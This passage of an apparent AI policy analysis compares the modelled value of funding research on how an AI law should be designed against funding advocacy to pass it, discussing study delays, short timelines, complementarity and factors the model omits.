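| Research affects 50% of the law's value | 0.118 | 0.058 |
| Only three years remain | 0 | 0.071 |
| The study takes one year | 0.142 | 0.081 |
| The three-year study starts a year late | 0.043 | 0.081 |
| The three-year study starts two years late | 0.020 | 0.081 |

The order reverses when research affects more than about 33% of the law's value. No funder could estimate that share precisely enough to tell 30% from 35%, so the model does not support a general rule that advocacy should come first. In the model, delaying a study of statutory choices by one year removes about 40% of its value, and a two-year delay removes more than 70%.

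The third row contains the hurried funder's best argument. If the law must pass within three years or not at all, a three-year study would finish too late to improve it, but a one-year study still could. A funder with short timelines might therefore sensibly ask for faster research before giving up on research altogether.

Research and advocacy are rivals in the model, although they can help each other. Even with these numbers, paying for both adds 0.155, slightly more than the 0.152 sum of their separate effects, because advocacy also makes the law more likely to pass after the study is finished. The real benefit could be larger, because research can help advocates answer objections like Anthropic's to California's bill, and advocates can tell researchers which questions legislators are asking.

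Some of the other factors left out of the calculation favour advocacy. Legislators may ignore the study, and if they would use it only half the time, its value falls from 0.071 to about 0.036. The three-year study can improve only laws passed after it is finished, and a law passed in year five may be worth less than one passed in year two. Getting the first version right also matters less if Congress is likely to correct its mistakes soon afterwards.

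Other considerations favour research. The model assumes that the law does good, but if it might do harm, it becomes less valuable to raise its chance of passing and more valuable to find the flaw beforehand. Several legislatures can also use the same study. Its value would double if a second legislature had the same odds of passing a similar law, whereas a lobbyist's meetings in Washington would do little for a bill in Albany.

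The model also leaves out research on choices that can wait, which stays useful after the law passes. A funder could reasonably have put off research on guidance and inspection schedules until there was an agency to use it. But legislators had to settle pay, fees, penalties, court review and powers to demand information first, and researchers could already study these in older agencies. GAO, for example, had published its review of the chemicals law more than 20 years before the first philanthropic grants for AI policy.
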